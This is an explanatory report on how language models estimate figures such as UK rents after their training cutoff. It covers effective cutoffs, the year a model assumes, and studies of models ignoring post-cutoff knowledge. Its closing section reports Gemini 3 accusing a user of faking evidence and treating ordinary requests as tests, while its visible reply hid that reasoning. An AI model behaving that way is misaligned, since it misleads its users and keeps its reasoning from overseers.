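# How language models reason about quantities that changed after their training cutoff

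## What a model needs in order to estimate a figure that has changed

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn to continue a passage, and so to answer questions, from a very large collection of text that ends at some date. People keep using a model for months or years after that date, and many of the numbers they ask about change in the meantime. Unless the model can look up the current number, it has to estimate it from an old one.

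Someone might ask a model in late November 2026 what the average private tenant in the UK pays in rent each month, when the model's training text ends in late 2024. The latest official average is £1,411, for October 2026, according to Financial News' *UK rent inflation holds at 3.8% as London house prices fall 3.5%* (2026). The Intermediary's *Private rents up 5% as house price growth slows* put the October 2025 average at £1,360 after a 5.0% rise, so the October 2024 average was about £1,295. Rents were rising much faster around the model's cutoff. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) bulletin *Private rent and house prices, UK* for December 2024 reported growth of 8.7% in the year to October. A model that repeats the 2024 average is £116 too low, while one that adds two more years of growth at 8.7% gets £1,530, which is £119 too high.

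### Training, cutoffs and answers from memory

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in the text collection. Most of what the model can recall about the world comes from this stage. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, a purpose that Anthropic (2026), the company behind Claude, describes in its *Transparency Hub*. Post-training can also add newer facts and affects how readily the model declines to answer a question or attaches a warning to a figure.

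The training cutoff is the date after which, by the developer's own statement, the training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four models it compares. Two years is a long gap by that standard, but older models stay in use. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) includes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose reported cutoff is September 2024. The gap also grows over a model's normal life. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a January 2026 cutoff, a release on 9 June 2026 and retirement no earlier than 9 June 2027, by which time the training data will be about seventeen months old. (Stated cutoffs are themselves approximate: what a model can actually recall may run a few months past the date, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns, or thin out well before it.)

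A closed-book answer is one the model gives from memory, without search or supplied documents. Developers offer search tools to get around the cutoff, and OpenAI recommends them for this purpose in its help pages. Search solves much of the problem when the model uses it. But a model can fail to recognize that a question depends on the date, as Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMLagBench*, and then it still gives the old figure.

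*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured how well small models trained on text up to September 2017 predicted the words of articles from 2018 and 2019. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was up to 16% higher than that of identical models trained on the same amount of text, including some from the test period. The gap widened month by month, and fastest for proper nouns and numbers. The experiment did not test whether models could estimate present values, so it shows that their knowledge becomes outdated but not how they deal with it.

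### Three inputs, each of which can be wrong

An estimate of a present figure from an old one can be written as

x_r(1 + g)^(d − r)

Here x_r is the value the model remembers from training as the latest one, and r is the date of that value. d is the date the model takes to be today, so d − r is its estimate of the elapsed time in years. g is the yearly growth rate it assumes over that period, written as a decimal (0.05 for 5%).

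The remembered value can be wrong for reasons other than forgetting. Statistics come out late. The ONS published its November 2024 rents on 18 December, so a model whose text stopped at the end of November could have October's figures at best. The model may also recall the wrong series. In late 2024 the ONS published UK rent growth but no UK average in pounds, which it planned to add after a change of method in March 2025. A model trained up to the end of 2024 therefore could not have read the UK average of £1,295. It might instead recall £1,319, the November average for Great Britain, or £1,362, the average for England. Using England's figure for the whole UK makes the starting point about 5% too high, which is more than a year of rent growth at the 2026 rate.

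Some products give the model the current date. Anthropic's system prompt for its Claude apps, the instructions placed before each conversation, has a slot for it, according to Willison's *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). Developers who use the same model through its programming interface do not get that prompt, according to Anthropic's *System prompts* page. Without a date, a model may place the present near the end of its training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) finds this tendency even in models' verb tenses.

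Growth is the hardest of the three, because the model can have everything right up to the cutoff and still be wrong about what came next. UK rent growth reached a record 9.2% in March 2024 and was still 8.7% in October. By June 2026 it had fallen to 3.3%, according to the ONS. Accurate recall of the earlier figures would not have revealed that slowdown. A well-informed person in 2024 might still have expected some slowdown, because record growth rates seldom last, and chosen a value of g below 8.7%.

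Errors in the inputs can also cancel. Suppose a model starts from £1,295, expects rents to keep rising at 8.7%, and takes the year to be 2025. It adds one year of growth instead of two and answers £1,408, which is only £3 from the true figure even though the growth rate and the year are both badly off. An accurate answer is therefore weak evidence that the inputs were right, and when the answer is wrong, it doesn't show which input caused the error. To check the inputs, an experimenter has to ask separately for the last figure the model recalls and its date, or put today's date in the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

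This framework is a way to interpret the evidence, not a claim about how models compute. A model that writes out its reasoning may follow these steps. Another may produce "about £1,400" without separately estimating the date or the growth, or may repeat a forecast for 2026 published in 2024. The formula can still be used to analyse those answers, since any answer implies some combination of inputs.

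### How far an answer follows the trend

Two simple estimates serve as fixed points. The no-change estimate is the remembered value given unaltered as the present value. The trend estimate is the remembered value carried forward to the real present date at its earlier growth rate. The extrapolation share, w, measures how far an answer lies from the first towards the second:

w = ln(answer / x_r) / ln(trend / x_r)

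Logarithms are useful here because growth compounds, and successive percentage changes can be added once they are expressed as logarithms. A w of 0 means the model repeated the old figure, and a w of 1 means it extended the old trend in full. A negative w means the answer moved against the trend, and a w above 1 means it overshot it.

In an invented example, the remembered value is 100, past growth is 5% a year, and two years have passed. The true value is now 118, and the model's estimate is 103. The trend estimate is 100 × 1.05², or 110.25. So w, the fraction of the trend's logarithmic growth that the model's estimate includes, is ln(1.03)/ln(1.1025), which is 0.0296/0.0976, or about 0.30.

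The answer of 103 is also 15 below the true value of 118. On a log scale, the gap is ln(118/103), or 0.136, of which 0.068 lies between the answer and the trend estimate and another 0.068 between the trend estimate and the true value. About half of the error therefore comes from extending the trend too little. The other half comes from a change in the trend itself, from 5% a year to about 8.6%, which the model could not have known from its training data. Only the first half is a fault in the estimate. An experiment that compares answers only with true values will combine the two, so it will overstate how much models under-extend trends when growth speeds up and understate it when growth slows.

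The share does not show why an answer falls short. A model can arrive at 103 by assuming growth of 1.5% for two years or by applying the full 5% for only seven months. A higher w is also not always better. In the rent example, a perfect answer has a w of about 0.51, because rents kept rising at roughly half their earlier pace.

If a series has no trend, w is undefined because its denominator, ln(1), is zero. If the trend is slight, w is nearly useless. For example, when a price has grown by 0.5% a year, the two-year trend adds about 1%, so a model that rounds its answer up by 1% goes from a w of 0 to a w of 1.

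Rates such as inflation or unemployment need a different benchmark from price levels. A rent that rose 8.7% last year will probably be higher next year, but an inflation rate that rose last year has no similar tendency to keep rising, because rates tend to drift back towards some usual level. It makes sense to compare an estimate of a rate with the last known value and the long-run average (or a central bank's target). Errors should be counted in percentage points, since inflation can fall below zero, where logarithms are undefined. Annual rent inflation in the UK was 8.7% in October 2024, 5.0% in October 2025 and 3.8% in October 2026. A model that answered "8.7%" in late 2026 would be 4.9 points out, a much worse miss than if it had repeated the old rent in pounds.

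### What a sensible answer looks like for different quantities

Rents, wages and populations mostly follow slow trends, so a good closed-book answer extrapolates from the old figure and explains the reasoning. A model trained to late 2024 and asked about rents in November 2026 might start with the last average it recalls, £1,319 for Great Britain, explain that rents were then rising by about 9% a year and that growth has probably slowed, and estimate £1,450. A range from £1,319 (no growth) to £1,570 (two more years at 9.1%) would have contained the true UK average.

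Fuel prices, share prices and exchange rates are volatile, so their past trends are of little use for estimating current values. Suppose a price typically moves up or down at random by 6% a month. After 24 months, it will typically have moved about 29% (6% times the square root of 24), while a trend of 3% a year would account for only about 6%. The last known price is then a good central estimate, but the model should give a wide range with it and avoid presenting it as today's price.

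Some series run smoothly until a war, a new tax or an epidemic breaks the trend. A model cannot foresee most breaks, but it should account for those announced before its cutoff, such as a tax rise already in law. For the rest, it can only estimate the figure assuming nothing large has happened, and allow for the chance that something has. Sometimes the model has no old figure to start from. Lazaridou and colleagues give "How many people have been infected by COVID-19?" as an example of a question whose answer changes with time, and a model trained on text from before late 2019 would have had no remembered value for it.

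Their other example, whether the USA has ever had a female vice president, is a discrete change. The answer switches from no to yes, so no growth rate or extrapolation share applies. Office-holders and legal limits also change this way. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B indirectly about a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood, it relied on outdated and less protective US standards. The EU had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, after the researchers' estimate of the model's knowledge cutoff. The model gave no hint that its answer might be out of date. Telling it the date would not have been enough to fix this, because it would also have had to take into account that regulators revise exposure limits.

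The sensible answer to a question about an office-holder names the last one known, gives the date of that information, and considers whether an election or the end of a term has come since. Anthropic asks for something close to this in its published system prompt, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). It tells the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would when talking to someone from the present date. On current office-holders, the model should give its latest information from before the cutoff, note that this may be outdated, and point to web search. It should also flag any specific figure it cannot verify. The prompt has no instruction on whether to carry an old price forward, and its instructions do not prove that the model follows them.

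A model can get a fact wrong even when its training cutoff is later than the event. Willison recounts that Anthropic had to tell its Claude 4.6 models who the US president was, because otherwise they would deny that Donald Trump held the office. Yet Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* dates the end of these models' training data to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration.

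### Confidence and ranges

Even a careful estimate can be wrong, so a model also needs good calibration, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be correct. Counting correct answers alone does not measure this. In Anthropic's closed-book test of facts on 41 subjects, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got more questions right than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong, so it declined fewer. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

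The usual measure for numerical estimates is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside a forecaster's ranges. A forecaster's 90% ranges should contain the true value about 90% of the time. The width of the ranges matters too, because a model could put every British rent between £100 and £10,000 and almost never miss. A large number of questions can also mislead, because a hundred British prices in the same month all depend on the same inflation since the cutoff. If that inflation was a surprise, many of the ranges will miss the true values together.

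## Where a model's knowledge of figures ends

If a developer states a training cutoff of December 2024, the latest rent the model learned could easily be from a year earlier. News stories about a month appear at once, but books, annual reports and academic papers follow months or years later, so text collected up to December 2024 includes much less about that autumn than text collected up to 2026 would. Old web pages also still show old values. Statistical agencies revise many of their figures, so the training text contains several values for the same month.

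The effective cutoff is the date at which a model's measured knowledge of a given kind of fact ends. One model can have several effective cutoffs. For example, its knowledge of football results may end later than its knowledge of rents.

### Old copies of the same page

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to measure it. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various open models predicted the text. A model should best predict the version closest to the one it trained on, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

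For three models trained on the Pile, a public text collection, the method pointed to March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Most of the old text came through Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose new editions still contain many old pages. Filters meant to remove duplicates had missed these copies, often because they differed in trivial ways such as spacing or citation numbers. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020 because other sites carry copies.

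The result for the Pile was sharp because its creators had included the 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A sister model trained without the repeats had an earlier and less sharply defined effective cutoff. How often a version occurs in the training text seems to matter more than how new it is. This is a problem for figures like a city's population, where the one current value can be outnumbered by years of outdated copies. For New York Times articles, which appear once and don't change, the measured cutoffs agreed with the stated ones, at least for the older models that could be compared.

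Perplexity has limits as a measure. It shows which wording a model finds familiar, not whether the model can state the number in the text, and it requires access to the model's word probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. (*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* repeats the measurement on five models that Cheng and colleagues did not cover.)

When a model's training text is public, researchers can search it. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) searched the training text of OLMo 2, an open model, for 14-word passages from the statements and minutes of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. It found 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and none from 2023 onwards. The last document it found dates from 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. Coverage also varied by type of document. Up to 2022,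 it found 183 of 189 statements, which newspapers quote widely, but only 69 of 183 sets of minutes. An exact search misses paraphrases, so OLMo 2 may know some later decisions from news reports that paraphrased them.

### Measuring the cutoff with dated events

LLMLagBench, a benchmark by Pęzik and colleagues, can test any model that answers questions. It contains 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 whose answers were hard to predict, such as the date an actor died. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and a statistical procedure looks for dates at which the average score suddenly drops. The table lists the dates of these drops alongside the developer's stated cutoff and the cutoff the model gives when asked.

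| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

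Asking a model is a poor way to find its cutoff. Grok-4 gave a date a year too early, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave one two years earlier than even its measured cutoff.

A single date can mislead, as it does for Claude Sonnet 4. The model's average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. In the middle period it declined to answer 47% of the questions. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such steps reflect separate phases of training, with a full first phase and a thinner update. That may be right for some models, but more than a dozen models from nine developers show a drop in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a training phase in the same month. A change in the mix of questions, or in the amount of news available on the open web from then on, would explain the coincidence better.

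The scores also depend on whether a model is willing to answer, since it may decline to give an answer it has learned. The prompt included an instruction not to speculate, and post-training makes some models refuse questions about anything near their cutoff. Refusals matter less for gpt-oss-120b, which refused only 32% of questions about the period after its measured cutoff and got most of the others wrong.

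A model can know about an event without knowing the figures involved. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) comes closer to testing knowledge of figures, using US economic data. Jia gave each model only a month, asked many times which way the market outcome had gone, and defined the effective cutoff as the last month for which the recall rate stayed above 10%. The effective cutoffs for twelve models ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of the twelve also have an official cutoff. The measured cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the official one for five models, the same for one, and a month later for one. GPT-5.5, for example, had a measured cutoff of June 2025 and a stated cutoff of December 2025. Three small models did no better than chance at recalling outcomes, so Jia reports no cutoff for them.

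Llama 3.1 70B appears in both studies. Its cutoff on Jia's test matches the stated date of December 2023, but its score on the news questions had already fallen by September. Both dates may not hold for other quantities, such as British rents. Jia's test also covers only the direction of a change, and a model may well have learned that a market fell without having learned any figures.

### Which figures a model recalls, and in which version

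In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose stated cutoff is April 2024, could recall exact figures. They asked it for quarterly values of four US series going back to the 1940s, repeating each question ten times and averaging the answers. The model could not look anything up, and almost all the figures came from before the cutoff, so the test measures memory rather than estimation.

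For the 2010s, the model's typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.07 percentage points for the unemployment rate, 0.15 for consumer price inflation, 1.07 for GDP growth and 2.60 for growth in industrial production. The last two series jump from quarter to quarter, and the model mostly missed the jumps, although it followed recessions and recoveries in GDP well. The GDP figures it recalls are therefore closer to a smoothed version of the series than to exact copies of the published figures.

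Errors also roughly doubled for most of the four series over the year before the cutoff. This rests on only a handful of quarters, but it is consistent with the explanation Crane and colleagues propose, that the last months before the cutoff are thinly documented. The prompt required a number even when the model was unsure, and the model gave estimates for quarters up to 2027. These estimates continued smoothly from the cutoff and missed the weak GDP figure for early 2025.

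Revisions cause a different kind of error. The first official estimate of a quarter's GDP growth gets most of the press coverage, while later revisions interest mainly specialists. When Crane and colleagues asked for the fully revised figure, the model's answers best matched a mixture of the two published figures, with a weight of 0.59 on the revised figure and 0.41 on the first release. When they asked for the first release, the weights were 0.66 on the first release and 0.34 on the revised figure. If an agency first reported growth of 2% and later revised it to 3%, a model with these weights would put the revised figure at about 2.6%, which matches neither published figure.

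In the previous section's formula, this puts an error into the remembered value before any time has passed. It can also distort the growth rate. If a model calculates growth from two remembered levels, the earlier a first release and the later revised upwards by 1%, it will count the revision as growth.

There are signs that models also blend figures from neighbouring quarters. Crane and colleagues told the model to ignore everything after the quarter in question, then checked whether its errors still moved with the following quarter's surprise, the part of growth that professional forecasters had not expected. The errors did, but only after the analysis controlled for current and past growth and for the forecasters' expectations, and Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The evidence also depends on the forecasters having made good use of what they knew, which Eliseev and Seleznev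 (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, consider a strong assumption.

A model may also be unsure which figures were available on a given day. For every day in a 60-week period from January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked the same model to act as an analyst at 5 p.m. and name the month covered by the latest release of each of 13 economic indicators. For each indicator, there were few days (under 7%) when most of the model's answers cited a release that had not yet been published. But those days differed between indicators, so on 20.2% of days most answers made this mistake for at least one indicator. Some of these mistakes are reasonable. In January 2015 the unemployment figures came out on the 9th, but the model expected them on the 2nd, which would have been a normal release date.

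The opposite mistake, giving an old release when a newer one was out, was even more common. Some answers gave being "conservative" as the reason. A new prompt told the model to name the newer release whenever it was at least 51% sure. That improved accuracy for construction spending but reduced it for consumer prices, where the model more often named a release that was not yet out. These dates were about ten years before the cutoff, and plenty of text covers them. A model has less text to draw on for the last release before the cutoff.

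### Information from after the cutoff

A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, the date a developer gives may cover only pretraining, while post-training uses examples and human ratings collected later. A rater who knows that prices have risen since the cutoff may prefer the answer with the higher price. System prompts can add later facts too. One in Claude's app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

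A model's information about recent changes is likely to be patchy. A system prompt that names the new president doesn't update what the model knows about rents, and a model that gets one recent fact right may be a year out of date on another.

Hidden knowledge of events after a model's stated cutoff is also hard to prove. The paper's main example is GPT-4o, which normally denied knowing of any event after October 2023. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November, which was not announced until 8 November. This suggests hidden knowledge, but the press had discussed a possible visit in October, and the paper acknowledges that the model might have guessed the date.

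A model can score above chance on figures it has never seen. Arunkumar and colleagues asked models whether US growth in a given quarter was above 2%, supplying only the date. One small model, trained only on text from before 2012, scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To test whether a model remembers an outcome, researchers should therefore compare its score with those of models that could not have seen the outcome, as Arunkumar and colleagues do, rather than with chance.

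### Why past dates make a poor test

Researchers can test how models estimate later figures by asking about dates after the cutoff and waiting for the official numbers, but this is slow and yields few data points. Many therefore use decades of existing data instead. They tell a model that the year is, say, 2015, forbid it to use anything it knows from later, and compare its forecasts with what happened.

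The shortcut gives flattering results. When Crane and colleagues used it to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet forecast one quarter ahead, the model was about as accurate as the median professional forecaster and often slightly better. It was also only modestly less accurate than when they let it recall the answer, which raises the suspicion that it was still relying on recall. *ChatMacro*, a San Francisco Fed paper by Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), compared simulated forecasts with real ones. ChatGPT's simulated past forecasts of US inflation were comparable to standard benchmarks, but its real-time forecasts were "largely inaccurate and stale".

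Eliseev and Seleznev, economists at the Bank of Russia, devised a test of whether a model follows an instruction to ignore information from after a given date. Their prompt supplies the latest interest rate, growth and inflation, so the model need not recall them, and asks for the interest rate a year ahead. One version gives the current date as 15 May 2005 and tells the model not to use knowledge from after May 2002. The other keeps the same figures and instruction but gives the current date as 15 February 2030. A model that ignored everything after May 2002 would have no basis for different forecasts, because it would be using no training data about either year.

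They ran this for 80 forecast dates between 2005 and 2025 on three open-weight models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 100 forecasts for each date and version. None of the models passed. A model might react to the year 2030 for some other reason, so a further test moved the ban close to the models' release dates and varied the pretended date up to 2035. With some exceptions, the forecasts changed much less than they had between real and fake dates.

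A second version of the test bans only information from after the forecast date, so the model may use anything up to May 2005. The models failed this version too. Part of the reason may be the context in their training data, which includes a great deal about 2005, such as policy speeches and commentary, but nothing from 2030. Even a model that never used later information could therefore do better on past dates than on the dates its users care about.

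In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' answers benefit from knowledge the models were told not to use. They gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use nothing from after 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. They graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

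The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions, whereas a fully effective one would have left them doing equally well on both groups. Having them reason step by step did not fix this, and reading the reasoning did not help either, because about 98% of it contained no forbidden information. Models trained for reasoning included less forbidden information in their reasoning but kept a larger advantage (0.097 against 0.067 for the others). On an older question, whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash cited the parliaments that had ratified the accession and answered 100%. On a newer question, it was asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords in June 2025. It could only reason from a rate of about one signature a month to these principles for space exploration. It answered 67%, and no country signed.

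Question difficulty does not seem to explain the models' worse scores on the newer group, because Metaculus users scored almost the same on both groups, with 0.232 on the older and 0.243 on the newer. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24, a difference of 0.13. The paper reports smaller average gaps elsewhere for reasoning and other models under the instruction, from 0.064 to 0.097, but even 0.064 is nearly six times the gap for Metaculus users.

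The timing is even more convincing, because question difficulty cannot explain why two models get worse at different times. GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff around the start of 2025. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2's error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known.

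These questions were about events, and the problem may be smaller for obscure figures. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions and only 33% for geopolitical ones, probably because elections and wars get much more coverage. But inflation and interest rates are well known, and the fake date tests failed on those kinds of figures.

A sound test of estimation therefore uses figures first published after the model's release, with search switched off. The release date is safer than the stated cutoff because nothing later can be in the model's weights, though a system prompt may still add facts. It is best to leave out the months between the effective and the stated cutoff, since a model may recall some of their figures and have to estimate others. Comparing several models on one fixed period can mix recall with estimation in the same way. In one of Jia's tests, a model correctly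 dated 11 of 16 undated economic snapshots from a period that was supposedly after its cutoff, but it turned out to remember more than half of the months in that period. For the months it did not remember, it got 3 out of 8, and eight snapshots are too few to say much about any model.

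## What date the model takes to be today

A language model's weights stay the same after training ends, so they contain no information about whether a question is being asked a week after release or two years later. The model can get the current date from the conversation or from a tool. Otherwise, it can only infer the date from its training text, all of which is older than the question.

If a model takes today to be the date of its remembered value, the elapsed time is zero and its estimate is the old figure, whatever growth rate it uses. The error from a wrong date is larger for quantities that change faster. If the model's date is ten months behind, its estimate leaves out a rise of about 4% for a rent growing by 5% a year, and 40% for a figure growing by 50% a year.

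### The year in a model's grammar and the year it states

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, by a team at Stanford University, measures a model's assumed year in two ways. One uses verb tense. A model will most likely continue "In 1960 there" with "was", and "In 2050 there" with "will" or "is". The team went through the years in order and noted the first one at which the present and future forms (is, are, will) were together more likely than the past forms (was, were). This report calls that year the tense year.

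For 13 base models, which have gone through pretraining but not post-training, the tense year was on average 0.85 years away from the training cutoff. It matched the cutoff year for four models, was one or two years early for eight, and was a year late for one. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues, which dates only a model's Wikipedia text, was off by 2.71 years on the same models. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only slightly, to 0.75 years, and for one model it gave January 2029, five years too late.

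The tense year seems to come from the statistics of the training text. People writing in 2022 put 2021 in the past tense and 2023 in the future, so the tenses in a collection of text show when it was written. The tense year of OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter version was 2021 after the first stage of pretraining, on general web text, and 2023 after the second, on a smaller, selected mix. When the Stanford team counted which tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of the two text collections, the counts gave tense years of 2020 and 2024. Nothing in this process accounts for the time between when the text was written and when the user asks a question.

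The other way is to ask the model directly, with ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" Base models do badly at this. The small OLMo 2 model gave 2011 on average, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts, and the 7-billion-parameter version gave 2016. After supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from example prompts with written answers, both models answered 2023 whenever they gave a year. The probability they assigned to their answer rose from about 6% to between 50% and 60%. 2023 was both the cutoff year and the most frequent year in the fine-tuning examples.

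To find out which part of fine-tuning was responsible, the team retrained the small model on altered examples. After they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still favored a single year, but that year was 2021 and its probability was only 19%, while a comparison model trained on the full set gave its top year 48%. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, the model gave 2223. So fine-tuning teaches a model to name a single year, and the dates in the examples largely determine which one. For OLMo 2, that year had ended before the developer released either model.

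### The year implied by remembered facts

A model's answers about facts that change give a third indication of what date it takes to be today. The Stanford team chose 18 facts that change every so often, such as the host of the latest Winter Olympics, the UK prime minister and the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. They asked the two OLMo 2 models about each fact in three wordings and worked out the years in which each answer would have been right. A model that names Pyeongchang as the latest Winter Olympics host is answering as if it were between 2018 and 2021.

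The base models gave the answer that was current in 2023 for 4% of the prompts and a real but older answer for 81%. For the other 15%, they named someone or something that had never held the title. The fine-tuned versions gave the current answer for 25% of the prompts, declined to answer 54%, and invented an answer for 5%.

This result bears more directly on numerical estimates than the tense test does. A base model whose use of tense implied that the year was 2023 usually named a prize winner or prime minister from years earlier. If its knowledge of prices lags in the same way, its latest rent figure might date from 2020. It would then need to add three years of growth to reach 2023, and three more to reach the actual year, 2026. Both models are small, though, and larger ones may recall recent facts better.

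The tense test also failed when the prompt named an event instead of a year. Prompts such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there" mostly produced the past tense, even for events after the cutoff. The models had learned to link a written year to a tense, but did not work out an event's year and choose the tense to match.

### What a date in the prompt changes

The simplest way to correct a model's assumed date is to write the real one in the system prompt. The Stanford team tested this with the sentence "The current year is ...", filling in each year from 1900 to 2250. A version of the small OLMo 2 model that they had fine-tuned with this kind of sentence in its prompts stated the given year in 94.6% of cases. A version without this training did so in 50.7% of cases and was almost seven years off on average. The prompt had little effect on the tense year, which matched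 the given year in 1.7% of cases for the first version and 1.4% for the second, and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

Larger models did better, but not reliably. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both stated the given year every time. The tense year followed it in 53.3% of cases for the 27B model, the best result for any model, but in only 1.1% for the 9B model. Even when asked directly, Google's Gemma 3 27B stated the right year in just 29.6% of cases.

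The team also tried to change the year the small model takes to be the current one, by fine-tuning on examples with shifted years and by weight editing, which directly alters a few of the model's internal numbers. They made separate edits for the stated year and for the link between years and tenses. The table gives results for five of the eight target years, with the stated year first in each cell and the tense year second.

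| Target year | Year in the prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit to the stated year | Edit to the tense link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
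| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Fine-tuning moved the tense year part of the way toward targets a few decades ahead, but not toward past years or 2223. The edits changed whichever year they aimed at and left the other unchanged. Experiments on the larger OLMo 2 model suggest why. Swapping one component of the model's internal representation of the year, in much the same place across many layers, switched its choice of tense. The team found no such place for the direct question, where the parts of the network that mattered changed with the wording, for example between "current year" and "date today".

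The Stanford team did not ask for prices or statistics, so the gap between 94.6% and 1.7% is not a measure of how often a date in the prompt fails to change a numerical estimate. A model that writes out "my last figure is from 2024 and it is now 2026" is using the stated year, which a prompt changes easily. There is also some evidence that a date can affect numbers, since it changed the interest rate forecasts in Eliseev and Seleznev's fake date tests. (That shows an effect of the date, not that the models calculated elapsed time correctly.)

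A model that correctly states the year may still give an outdated figure. If it answers a question about rent without reasoning first, the number may come from an association between words, and the date in the prompt may have little influence on it. Asking for the year is therefore not enough to check whether a model has allowed for the time since its training.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

A model can also reject the date. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 through early access. According to his post, reproduced in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model refused to accept that the year was 2025. When he gave it articles and images from that year, the model called them fake, accused him of making them with AI, and cited tiny details in image thumbnails as evidence. Karpathy later noticed that the search tool was off. With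 search on, the model looked up the date and accepted it. He thought this might have been an earlier version with an outdated system prompt, in which case the episode would not tell us much about the released model.

The released model had a similar problem, however. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked it to edit some text, with a system prompt that gave the date as 18 November 2025. She then read the summary of its reasoning that Google displays. Blair recounts in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* that the reasoning placed that date in the future and treated the newsletter as fiction, partly because the model did not recognize GPT-5 as a real product. The reasoning also referred to papers from 2023 and 2024 as the real world. The reply contained ordinary editing suggestions and mentioned none of this.

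Neither Karpathy nor Blair reported asking for a figure that changes over time. A model that reasons in this way could use either the date in its prompt or the date it treats as real. If asked for the current rent, it might adjust its old figure for the date in the prompt or repeat the old figure as current. A reader who sees only the answer could not tell which date the model had used.

Blair suspected that Google had trained the model so heavily on tests that it came to treat ordinary requests as tests too. In a later research update, from 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied what it calls date confusion, using 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026. The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo 3, an open model. The resulting model showed the confusion when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the training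 answers, but not when the team used the original Olmo answers. The confusion therefore came mostly from the answers. The experiment does not explain how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired the habit, so heavy training on tests remains a possible cause.

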